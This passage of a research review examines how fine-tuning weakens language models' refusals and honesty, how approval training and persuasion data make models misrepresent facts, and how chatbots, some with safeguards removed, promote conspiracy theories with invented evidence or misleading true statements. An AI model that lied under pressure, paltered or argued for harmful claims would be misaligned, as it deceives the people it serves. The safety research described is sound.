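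The Llama results also cover the model's general knowledge after fine-tuning and compare that fine-tuning with a lighter method, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Harmful requests it complied with | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 harmless examples, all parameters | 75.4% | 55.0% |
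| 100 harmless examples, lighter method | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 harmless examples, all parameters | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 harmless examples, lighter method | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Adjusting all the parameters did a lot of damage besides the loss of refusals. With 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, and no competent developer would release such a model. The last row is more worrying in practice, because Llama kept nearly all of its general knowledge but complied with almost half of the harmful requests. A developer who tested only whether the model still worked would have noticed little. The loss varies a lot between models, though. Under the same treatment, Qwen's compliance rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

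### Why refusals are easy to displace

A language model learns a great deal about harmful subjects from its training text before it receives safety training. Guo and colleagues argue that safety training leaves this knowledge in place and mostly changes how the model uses it. When the model recognises a harmful request, a late stage of its computation now leads to a refusal instead of an answer. They call this routing. If they are right, retraining can weaken refusals just by disturbing this late stage, without making the model forget anything.

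To test this, they measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the parameters. For each harmful request $i$ of $N$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of refusing, which is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect that probability. They combined these lists into a matrix called the empirical Fisher information,

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^{\top}$$

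The largest eigenvalue of $F$ measures how sensitive refusals are to the direction of change that affects them most. Guo and colleagues calculated it separately for each part of the model. The most sensitive directions, one per part, accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for a set of science questions. Refusals therefore seem to depend on fewer directions than knowledge does. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in one component of the final layer rose about elevenfold for refusals but only by a fifth for the science questions.

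They also looked at whether the model was leaning toward refusing or complying at each layer as it began its reply. In the retrained model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying started earlier and ended higher. Then they copied internal states from a version that refused into its retrained counterpart, one layer at a time. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but that state almost fully determines the next word, so copying it is close to copying the answer. Copying states at earlier layers had less effect. This result is more informative, because it suggests that the retrained model's last layers override what comes before them.

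The best evidence that the knowledge survives is how few safety examples it takes to restore refusals. Ten safety examples undid the effect of 100 harmless ones and brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues also made the model begin its reply with an apology, without any retraining, and compliance dropped from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They reason, correctly, that an apology teaches the model nothing about harm. But a refusal is also the most likely text to follow an apology, so this result is weaker evidence than the retraining.

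Some researchers instead blame particular training examples that happen to push the parameters against the earlier safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this idea with the 100 harmless examples that had the least conflict of this kind. Compliance was usually lower than with random examples but still exceeded 50%, so conflict can worsen the loss but isn't necessary for it. Others blame aggressive training settings, and the lighter method's results give that view some support. Qi and colleagues had suggested that the model forgets its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension. These explanations can all be partly right. Most of them treat safety training as a small change to a large model, but they differ over what displaces it. Guo and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether their account holds for the much larger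 models that companies sell.

Harmful behaviour may be harder to remove than refusals are to restore. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) took a small Google model that reads images and text and trained it on harmful material about one narrow subject. The model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too. About ten directions captured 60 to 70% of the variation in its internal activity, which Gulati and Raval take as a sign that the harmful behaviour also lies in a few directions. However, they measured the retrained model's overall activity, not how it differed from the original's, so some of this concentration may be normal. Further training on harmless answers reduced the bad behaviour considerably but did not eliminate it. The models in the other study may have recovered more fully because they had mostly stopped refusing,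 whereas this one had learned to do something harmful.

### What an honesty test measures

The fact-checks in the persuasion experiments compared a model's claims with the world. A model can fail such a check through ignorance, so the results don't reveal whether it was being dishonest. To separate the two, researchers ask the model the same thing twice. The first question is neutral, and they treat the answer as the model's belief. The second comes with pressure, such as a role in which the true answer would be inconvenient. If $x$ is the neutral question, $x_{\text{press}}$ the version with pressure, $M$ the model's answer and $b$ its belief, then the model is dishonest when

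$$M(x)=b\quad\text{but}\quad M(x_{\text{press}})\neq b$$

For example, when asked neutrally, a model may state that inspectors found harmful substances in a product, but when given the role of a salesperson, it may assure a customer that the product is healthy. "Belief" is shorthand for what the model answers when nothing pushes it toward another answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times therefore counts as honest.

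Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, used this test to find out whether training on mistakes makes a model dishonest about other things. They mixed varying amounts of wrong medical advice into about 10,000 ordinary training examples. When wrong advice made up only 1% of the data, Qwen2.5 scored about 25% lower than the original model for honesty on questions about facts it had been given. They report a fall of 8% for Llama 3.1.

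This result is surprising because the training examples contained errors but no instruction to lie. General ability stayed much the same. Llama scored about 70% on a broad knowledge test whether its training data contained no wrong advice or as much as 20%. Hu and colleagues ran these ability tests only with shares of 5% and above, but a 1% share presumably did no harm either. As with refusals, ordinary performance tests would not have exposed the problem.

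### Uneven results

Llama's detailed scores are more mixed than the headline result. The columns show scores on three parts of the test, and higher scores mean more honesty.

| Llama's training data | Facts it had been given | Requests for disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Clean data only | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| 1% wrong medical advice | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
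| 5% wrong medical advice | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 20% wrong medical advice | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |

On given facts, the model trained with 1% wrong advice scored slightly higher than the original model, which contradicts the reported fall of 8%. The row for 5% does show a fall of that size. The model trained only on clean data is a fairer baseline because it isolates the effect of the wrong advice. Against that baseline, 1% wrong advice lowered honesty by 20% on given facts and by 32% on disinformation. It made no difference on statistics, where training on clean data had already lowered honesty.

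So retraining on clean data can raise one kind of honesty and sharply lower another. The original Llama refused about 94% of harmful requests but was not very honest under pressure, scoring below 50 on two of the three parts of the honesty test. Its refusal rate therefore had much further to fall than its honesty scores.

Some scores rose after training on bad data. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on badly wrong medical advice alone, its honesty on given facts fell from 58.8 to 32.5, but its score on disinformation rose from 44.1 to 98.4. Correct medical advice had raised that score to 85.6, so most of the improvement did not come from the errors. Training on medical answers may have made the model worse at writing the fake material required in this part of the test, which would raise its score even if it were no more honest.

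Hu and colleagues also used a different test, which counts a model as deceptive when its written reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer doesn't. When 2% of the training data was wrong advice, Qwen's deception rate was 22.8%, compared with 18.9% after training on clean data. That is a difference of about seven answers on the 180-question test. Llama showed no clear increase until 30% of the data was wrong. The evidence that small amounts of bad data cause dishonesty under pressure is fairly good, but the evidence on deceptive reasoning is weak.

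Larger models seem vulnerable too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on four open-weight models with 27 to 235 billion parameters. When wrong medical advice made up 1% of the training data, the rate of dishonesty was still about 30 points higher than the original model's in Qwen3 and 24 points higher in ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Reducing the share of bad data helped somewhat in all four models. But the two studies share authors and methods, so this is not an independent replication. The comparison is also with the original models, so part of the rise may come from retraining itself rather than from the bad data.

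### When users reward the wrong answers

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues had Llama act as a therapist in conversations with users, each played by another language model. Some of these users, such as a recovering alcoholic looking for permission to drink, wanted approval for a harmful choice. Every user rated the therapist's replies, and Hu and colleagues then trained Llama on its highest-rated conversations, without adding any bad data.

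The retrained model's deception rate was 27.9% when all users were well-meaning and 30.5% when 10% of them sought approval for bad choices. The rate dipped to 28.8% at 20%, then rose to 33.5% at 50% and 36.5% at 100%. The small differences at the low end could easily be due to chance, but the overall trend is upward. Liu and colleagues saw the same upward trend in their larger models.

### How lost honesty returns

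Hu and colleagues found that models trained on errors also became less willing to admit that they didn't know something, which is a different kind of honesty from not lying. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama 3.1 to answer factual questions. The retrained model was less likely than the original to say when a question had no answer, for example because its premise was false, and made up an answer instead.

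Shi and colleagues then trained the model to admit ignorance again, and it recovered much of its lost honesty after only 60 training updates. To see whether the model could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, they trained a simple classifier on its internal activity, and the classifier separated the two well. A classifier trained on the original model's activity also worked on the retrained model without any adjustment, so both models represented the distinction in much the same way. Retraining had apparently changed the model's answers more than its ability to recognize unanswerable questions.

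Shi and colleagues also repaired the model more selectively. They identified a small set of parameters that mattered for honesty but not much for the new task, and returned them to their original values with a small correction. On one test of questions about things that don't exist, the model's score rose from 35 to 72 out of 100, while its accuracy on the new task stayed at about 30%. They reported, though, that the repair recovered only a third of the lost honesty on average.

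A classifier can find information in a model that the model never uses, so the internal evidence doesn't settle what the model "knows". The quick recovery is more persuasive and, together with the work on refusals, suggests that fine-tuning often changes how a model responds while leaving its knowledge intact. It is uncertain whether this extends to a model that has learned to lie for an advantage, because Shi and colleagues tested only whether models would admit ignorance.

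### Training to win an audience

In the studies above, models became less honest as a side effect of bad data or bad feedback. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to be popular also makes it less honest. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write product pitches, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each text was based on a factual source (a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article).

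For every source, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different life stories, who each commented on the two texts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful throughout, and the training did not directly reward false claims.

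The trained models won slightly more often than the untrained versions. With text feedback, their win rates ranged from 50.5% to 57.5%, where 50% is a tie. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new texts per task for several kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the share of texts it flagged before and after text-feedback training, with the relative change in brackets.

| Behaviour | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
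| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% to 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% to 29.9% (+12%) | 23.0% to 25.0% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% to 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% to 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (+40%) |

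The relative figures make the changes look larger than they are. The 40% rise in Qwen's sales pitches is about four more pitches in 1,024, and its sales hardly improved. The 189% rise in disinformation in its social media posts is more substantial, at about 32 more posts. But Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training and still won more often, so success didn't depend on it. Populist rhetoric rose in every case, but whether El and Zou should have counted it as misbehaviour is debatable, since a populist statement can be true.

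Most of the distortions were small. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. A pitch for a watch case called it silicone, which the product description never mentioned. People checked the automatic verdicts on only 20 texts for each kind of behaviour, which is too few to be confident about rates this low.

El and Zou repeated their experiments with a different simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose again, as did populist rhetoric. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models made more accurate claims after training by imitation. Training a model for an audience's approval can therefore make it less honest, but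 it doesn't do so reliably, and the effect depends on both the audience and the model.

The preference for the trained model carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. They showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama and one from the original, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is useful evidence that a simulated audience can stand in for a real one, which would remove much of the cost of collecting data. But the test covered only sales, so it provides little evidence about politics. El and Zou also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish invented facts.

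When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini in the same way, OpenAI's service rejected the training job because it concerned elections. The service did not block fine-tuning on sales or social media content.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Training on persuasion can also change when a model tries to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless topics, excluding any that were written to deceive. They then had a simulated user express doubt about a claim, without instructing the trained model to persuade. Another AI model judged whether the trained model tried to persuade the user anyway.

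The retrained model tried to argue for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23% for the original model. For claims that humans should have less control over AI, the rate rose from 25% to 33%. For plainly harmful claims, such as support for kidnapping, it rose from zero to 4%. For controversial political claims it barely changed (78% before and 77% after), but the test counted only arguments in favour of the claim. The examples suggest a broader shift, from tending to set out several points of view to tending to pick a side and defend it.

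Chang and colleagues also tried to produce the effect without retraining, by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote, but this made no consistent difference. They tested one small model with one set of training data, and they measured whether the model tried to persuade, not whether it would have changed anyone's mind. Still, the training data were truthful and harmless, so checking them for lies or dangerous topics would not have prevented the result.

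### Implications for a consensus model

Nobody is known to have run these tests on a consensus model, so what follows is inference.

Refusals are probably the least important thing a consensus model loses, because a request for an ordinary political argument rarely triggers one. The 2022 model had no refusals to lose. If someone builds a newer system by fine-tuning a commercial chatbot, that step might weaken the chatbot's refusals before anyone retrains it for persuasion. The 2022 model was trained on 3,880 texts, and Guo and colleagues saw large losses from harmless datasets in that size range.

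The original consensus training may already weaken honesty, because nothing in it required the statements to be accurate. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, even 1% of wrong answers had an effect. But those were confident answers to medical questions, and a mistaken reason inside a compromise statement may teach a model something quite different. Converting the model to persuasion could then weaken its honesty further. If a sponsor trained the writer on whichever texts moved people most, false claims might rise modestly and unevenly, judging by El and Zou's results, which are the closest evidence. Chang and colleagues' work suggests that the writer would also lose some of its habit of giving several sides, which a consensus statement depends on.

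A sponsor can avoid most of this by changing only the model that scores the writer's drafts. Selection can still favour less honest drafts, but in the persuasion experiments it lowered accuracy by only about two points. Selection therefore looks safer than retraining the writer for someone who wants an effective persuader that remains reasonably truthful.

If retraining made a consensus model dishonest, its owner could probably restore much of its honesty with a little further training. This would help a developer who caused the loss by accident and tests for it, but not the audience of a sponsor who benefits from the false claims, because only someone with access to the model can retrain it.

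## Persuasion by instruction alone, and the effect of requiring true claims

Retraining a model for persuasion is only worthwhile if the unmodified model would refuse the task, and on policy questions it evidently doesn't. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a few lines asking for facts and evidence made commercial chatbots more persuasive than selecting responses with a reward model did. But arguing for a policy is a legitimate task, so these results don't show whether an unmodified model would also mislead people when told to.

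*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. Each participant then had a written conversation, typically five to ten minutes long, with a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Afterward, they rated the theory again.

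Conspiracy theories suit this purpose because one side is usually wrong. An automatic fact-check with web search rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true. The experiments had no control group, but earlier work with the same method found that belief in a theory hardly changes when people talk to the model about something else.

### GPT-4o with and without its safeguards

One experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and another used the ordinary version. The same instructions told both versions to make the strongest possible case in the manner of a confident expert and allowed them to invent evidence.

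When arguing for a theory, the version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and the ordinary one raised it by 11.9. Both tried to make the case in 97% of the conversations that called for it. The 1.7-point gap could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3.9), and the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment because Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately. Removing the safeguards may have helped a little, but a sponsor would hardly need to do so, since the publicly available GPT-4o already argued for claims that were nearly all false and made up evidence for them.

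Arguing the correct side was not much of an advantage either. When arguing against the theories, the two versions lowered belief by 12.1 and 12.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the increases when they argued for them. In the experiment without safeguards, however, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants in that experiment rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after a conversation that misled them than after one that corrected them.

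More recent evidence from questions with a single right answer supports the same conclusion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people reasoning questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and had a language model argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Arguing for the right answer made the model more persuasive only when the person was already very confident. When participants never learned the correct answers, a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. Participants could in principle have worked out many of the answers themselves, which is rarely possible with claims about a secret plot or the effects of a tax.

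The false beliefs were at least reversible. After the second rating, Costello and colleagues warned everyone who had heard the AI argue for a theory that it might have misled them. These participants then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript and rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell to about six points below its starting level in the experiment without safeguards, and to three points below in the one with ordinary GPT-4o. One participant started at 49 on the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and ended at 10. But few people outside an experiment would get such a prompt and thorough correction, and this method only works when there are false claims to rebut.

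### What the truth instruction changed

In another experiment, ordinary GPT-4o received a truth instruction, which required "accurate and truthful arguments" and asked the model to aim for both factual accuracy and successful persuasion. The table compares the three experiments with GPT-4o. It covers only claims that supported the model's assigned side, and counts a claim as false if the automatic fact-check scored it below 40 out of 100.

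| Version of GPT-4o | Argued for the theory when told to | Rise in belief when told to argue for | Fall in belief when told to argue against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 97% | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary | 97% | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, with truth instruction | 85.2% | 4.55 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

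Requiring true claims reduced the effect of arguing for a theory by about 60%. Arguing against a theory worked about as well as before, with a small drop that is within the range of chance.

Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model had often begun by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations. In the remaining 85%, the model argued for the theory, but less successfully than before.

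A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Let $p$ be the share of conversations in which the model argues for the theory, $e_{\text{for}}$ the average change in belief when it does, and $e_{\text{not}}$ the average change when it doesn't. The overall effect is

$$E=p\,e_{\text{for}}+(1-p)\,e_{\text{not}}$$

With $E=4.55$, $p=0.852$ and $e_{\text{not}}=-14.4$, $e_{\text{for}}$ is about 7.8 points. This fits the finding by Costello and colleagues that the model kept 64% of its usual effect when it argued for the theory. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 of the 7.4 points lost, and conversations in which the model wouldn't argue for the theory for a little over 3.

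Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to those conversations, but on these figures weaker arguments accounted for at least as much of it. They may have accounted for more, because the model presumably abandoned the theories with the least true evidence, and its honest arguments for those would have been especially weak.

A sponsor trying to get around such an instruction can look for another model if one won't argue a case, but changing models doesn't help if there is little true evidence for the case.

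The evidence that the truth instruction works is weaker than the evidence that ordinary GPT-4o will mislead on request. Costello and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the experiments, and they didn't separately preregister the one that tested this instruction. Its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the other two, though age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed. The researchers also removed the permission to invent evidence when they added the demand for accuracy, so some of the improvement may have come from removing that permission. A sponsor whose prompt mentioned neither truth nor invention might get a result in between.

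The instruction can only work as well as the model can distinguish true claims from false ones. GPT-4o evidently could, since its false claims for the theories dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same general chat training, the larger ones made reliably more accurate claims. Even with a truth instruction, a small open-weight persuader would probably make more false claims than a larger model, because it has less factual knowledge.

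### Misleading people with true statements

Even when instructed to make true claims, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were nearly all false, though few of its own claims were false. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, or misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists paltering as one of several ways language models disregard truth.

For example, suppose a model must promote the theory about chemicals sprayed from aircraft using only accurate claims. It could truthfully point out that governments have seeded clouds to cause rain, and that the US Army secretly released particles over American cities during the Cold War. If the model leaves out that the trails behind aircraft are mostly ice crystals formed from water vapour, a reader may take these facts as support for the theory.

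*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication, which produces false content, from omission and pragmatic distortion. Omission leaves out relevant truths, and pragmatic distortion misleads through framing, emphasis or implication even though every statement is technically true. Someone who checks a text claim by claim will catch fabrication but can easily miss the other two.

Selection alone can have a very large effect. Let $H$ be a theory and $e_1,\dots,e_k$ a set of independent facts. Under Bayes' rule, a reader who learns these facts should revise the odds on $H$ to

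$$\frac{P(H\mid e_1,\dots,e_k)}{P(\text{not }H\mid e_1,\dots,e_k)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P(e_j\mid H)}{P(e_j\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose there are ten relevant facts. Three favour the theory and each doubles the odds, while seven count against it and each halves them. A reader who starts at even odds and hears all ten ends at 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. A reader who hears only the three favourable facts, and takes them for a fair sample, ends at 8 to 1, or 89%, even though every sentence they saw would pass a fact-check.

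Even when the model was free to lie, it could persuade people without making many false claims. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as its overall average. With the truth instruction, the most accurate quarter produced a rise of only 5.1 points, so average accuracy doesn't fully explain why the instruction reduced persuasion. A few false claims at key points may have made the difference, or the accurate conversations with ordinary GPT-4o may have been about more defensible theories.

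### Newer models

In the last of the four experiments, Costello and colleagues used four of the most advanced commercial models then available, all with default safeguards. The prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence, so any honesty had to come from their training.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
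| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly declined in another 15.6%. On average, people believed their theory less after these conversations. This is a better result than the truth instruction achieved with GPT-4o, even though GPT-5.2's prompt encouraged lying. It shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't mislead people about such theories, which the other three developers had not done.

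The share of Claude's claims that were false was about half that of Grok or Gemini, but Claude still had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a large effect didn't require a high rate of false claims. All three moved people further than GPT-4o had. Costello and colleagues call the effects broadly similar, although a rise of 23 points is nearly twice GPT-4o's 11.9. Part of the reason may be that the newer models wrote about twice as much text per conversation. The participants were also younger.

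Before and after the conversation, participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Here the truth did have an advantage. After a model argued against the theory, the share of participants who would publicly post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in its favour rose by about 9 points after conversations with Claude or Grok, just short of statistical significance, and did not change reliably with Gemini. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. The posts were hypothetical, though, because the researchers didn't want anyone to spread conspiracy theories.

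### Willingness to persuade on other topics

Researchers can't ethically try to talk people into violence or child abuse. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether models attempt persuasion, regardless of whether it works. In its Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, the tested model is told to persuade a user of a given statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts with little or no belief in the statement. A separate evaluator, also GPT-4o, judges whether each message has the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing the user's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. On a sample of messages, the evaluator agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time.

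The 600 statements range from harmless opinions about cake, through controversial views and conspiracy theories, to incitement to serious crimes. Every model argued for the harmless ones. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined to argue for some of the controversial views.

The models differed much more on serious crimes. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 such topics, but refused every time Kowal and colleagues asked it directly for help with the same acts. Its refusal training evidently covered helping with crimes better than arguing for them, so a model that scores well on ordinary refusal tests may still argue for things it would refuse to help with.

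Kowal and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Ordinary GPT-4o refused 9% to 39% of the time, depending on the type of crime, while the altered version refused at most 2% of the time. On harmless topics, the removal made almost no difference because GPT-4o already complied. Removing safeguards matters only for topics on which a model would otherwise refuse, which helps to explain the conspiracy experiments, where GPT-4o also complied almost every time.

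Some developers have since improved their models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for serious crimes. They also refused 15 to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for weakening human control over AI, which their predecessors had almost never refused.

Google's models were less consistent. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the researchers told Google about the worst results of the original tests, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme positions over 50 percentage points less often. Gemini 3 Pro then complied with nearly every request. Its compliance rate on serious crimes was about 90% at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much reasoning the model does before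 answering, and about 25% at a high one. The setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Someone who wants to avoid a cautious developer can also use an open-weight model. In a small project in early 2026, Begmuratov tested four of these models on 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and the models tried to persuade the user 85 to 100% of the time.

Results for one version of a model don't reliably predict results for the next, or even for the same version with a different prompt. GPT-5.1 refused to promote conspiracy theories at most a fifth of the time in the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, while GPT-5.2 failed to promote them in nearly four fifths of the conversations run by Costello and colleagues. Claude seems to have become more compliant, with some refusals by Opus 4.5 and 97% compliance by Opus 4.6. However, the prompts differed, and permission to invent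 evidence may have made GPT-5.2 more cautious. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because their research teams overlap and Costello and colleagues used the evaluation's method to measure compliance. No comparable tests of these models' successors appear to be public.

### Policy disputes

The sponsor of a converted consensus model would more likely want support for a policy, such as a congestion charge, than belief in a secret spraying programme. The truth instruction worked on conspiracy theories because the facts were against them, so the model either argued against the theory or ran short of good arguments. Both outcomes are less likely when the model is promoting a policy.

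Models seldom refuse to argue for a policy. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers chose 60 UK policy positions and checked at least five opening replies on each for refusals. One position on tax apparently triggered the model's safeguards, and the model compared approaches instead of arguing for it. The researchers reworded it slightly and kept it in the study. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models on immigration and the minimum wage, and all four changed people's views. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, but even Grok 4 did better than the human comparison.

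A consensus system that consists of prompts to a commercial chatbot therefore needs no retraining before it can argue for most policies.

True evidence is also easier to find. Someone can argue for a congestion charge with accurate figures on traffic and air quality, and against it with accurate figures on what low-paid drivers would pay. How much weight each deserves depends partly on values, which fact-checking can't settle. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims seemed to add little to persuasion, so banning them should make a persuader only slightly less effective.

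Political experiments with truth instructions are consistent with this. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe a study by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots told to stay respectful and factual campaigned for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They moved support by two to three points out of 100. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Voters' firmer existing choices probably explain the smaller effect in the presidential race better than the demand for facts does. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the instruction to be factual did not prevent errors, and chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more of them across countries and models.

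GPT-4.1 also persuaded people effectively when told to be truthful. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had it talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who saw no warning about bias, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. About a third of those who had held it strongly gave it up entirely. But GPT-4.1 always argued for the economists' view, so the task resembled arguing against a conspiracy theory, where the truth instruction had made GPT-4o only slightly less persuasive.

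No known experiment has compared the same model on the same policies with and without an instruction to be truthful, or had it argue truthfully for both sides of each question. The best guess is that the instruction reduces a model's persuasiveness only a little where there is good evidence on both sides, and more where a position rests on a factual mistake. A model told to argue truthfully that tax cuts pay for themselves might run short of evidence or argue the opposite, as GPT-4o did with conspiracy theories. But a sponsor who wants lower taxes can instead ask it to argue that people should keep more of what they earn.

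## How much tailoring a message to its audience adds

Experiments since the 2016 US presidential election suggest that microtargeting, which means choosing or writing messages to fit the known traits or opinions of particular people, usually adds less than its reputation implies. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data from 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements in that election. A consensus model tailors its statements to the people whose opinions it reads, so someone who turned one into a persuader might expect it to be unusually good at microtargeting.

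A campaign can tailor its messages in three ways. It can make several advertisements and choose which one each group sees, write a new message for each person from facts such as age, party or personality, or adapt during a conversation to what the person says. Language models make the most difference to the last two, because few campaigns could afford to have staff write a separate message for every voter. A consensus model retrained for persuasion would also write new messages, but it would base them on the reader's stated opinion instead of demographic facts.

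### The right comparison

Tailoring is worth only what it adds to the single message that works best on average, which a sponsor can always send to everyone more cheaply and without personal data. If a tailored message moves people by seven points compared with no message, but that single message would have moved them by six, tailoring added only one point.

Let $m_j(s)$ again be the movement of reader $j$ toward the sponsor's position after reading message $s$, and suppose there are $J$ readers. The most that tailoring can add is

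$$G=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_{s}\,m_j(s)\;-\;\max_{s}\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}m_j(s)$$

The first term gives each reader the message that moves them most, and the second gives everyone the same message.

Suppose a sponsor has two messages in favour of a congestion charge, and half of the readers are drivers and half are bus passengers. A message about faster buses moves drivers by 4 points and passengers by 8, an average of 6. A message about spending the money on road repairs moves drivers by 6 and passengers by 5, an average of 5.5. Sending each group the message that moves it more gives an average of 7, so tailoring adds one point over sending everyone the message about buses.

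$G$ is never negative for a sponsor who knows exactly how each reader would respond, but real sponsors have to guess. In the example, sending each group the wrong message gives an average of 4.5 points. The sponsor has to match readers to the right message more than 60% of the time to do better than sending everyone the message about buses.

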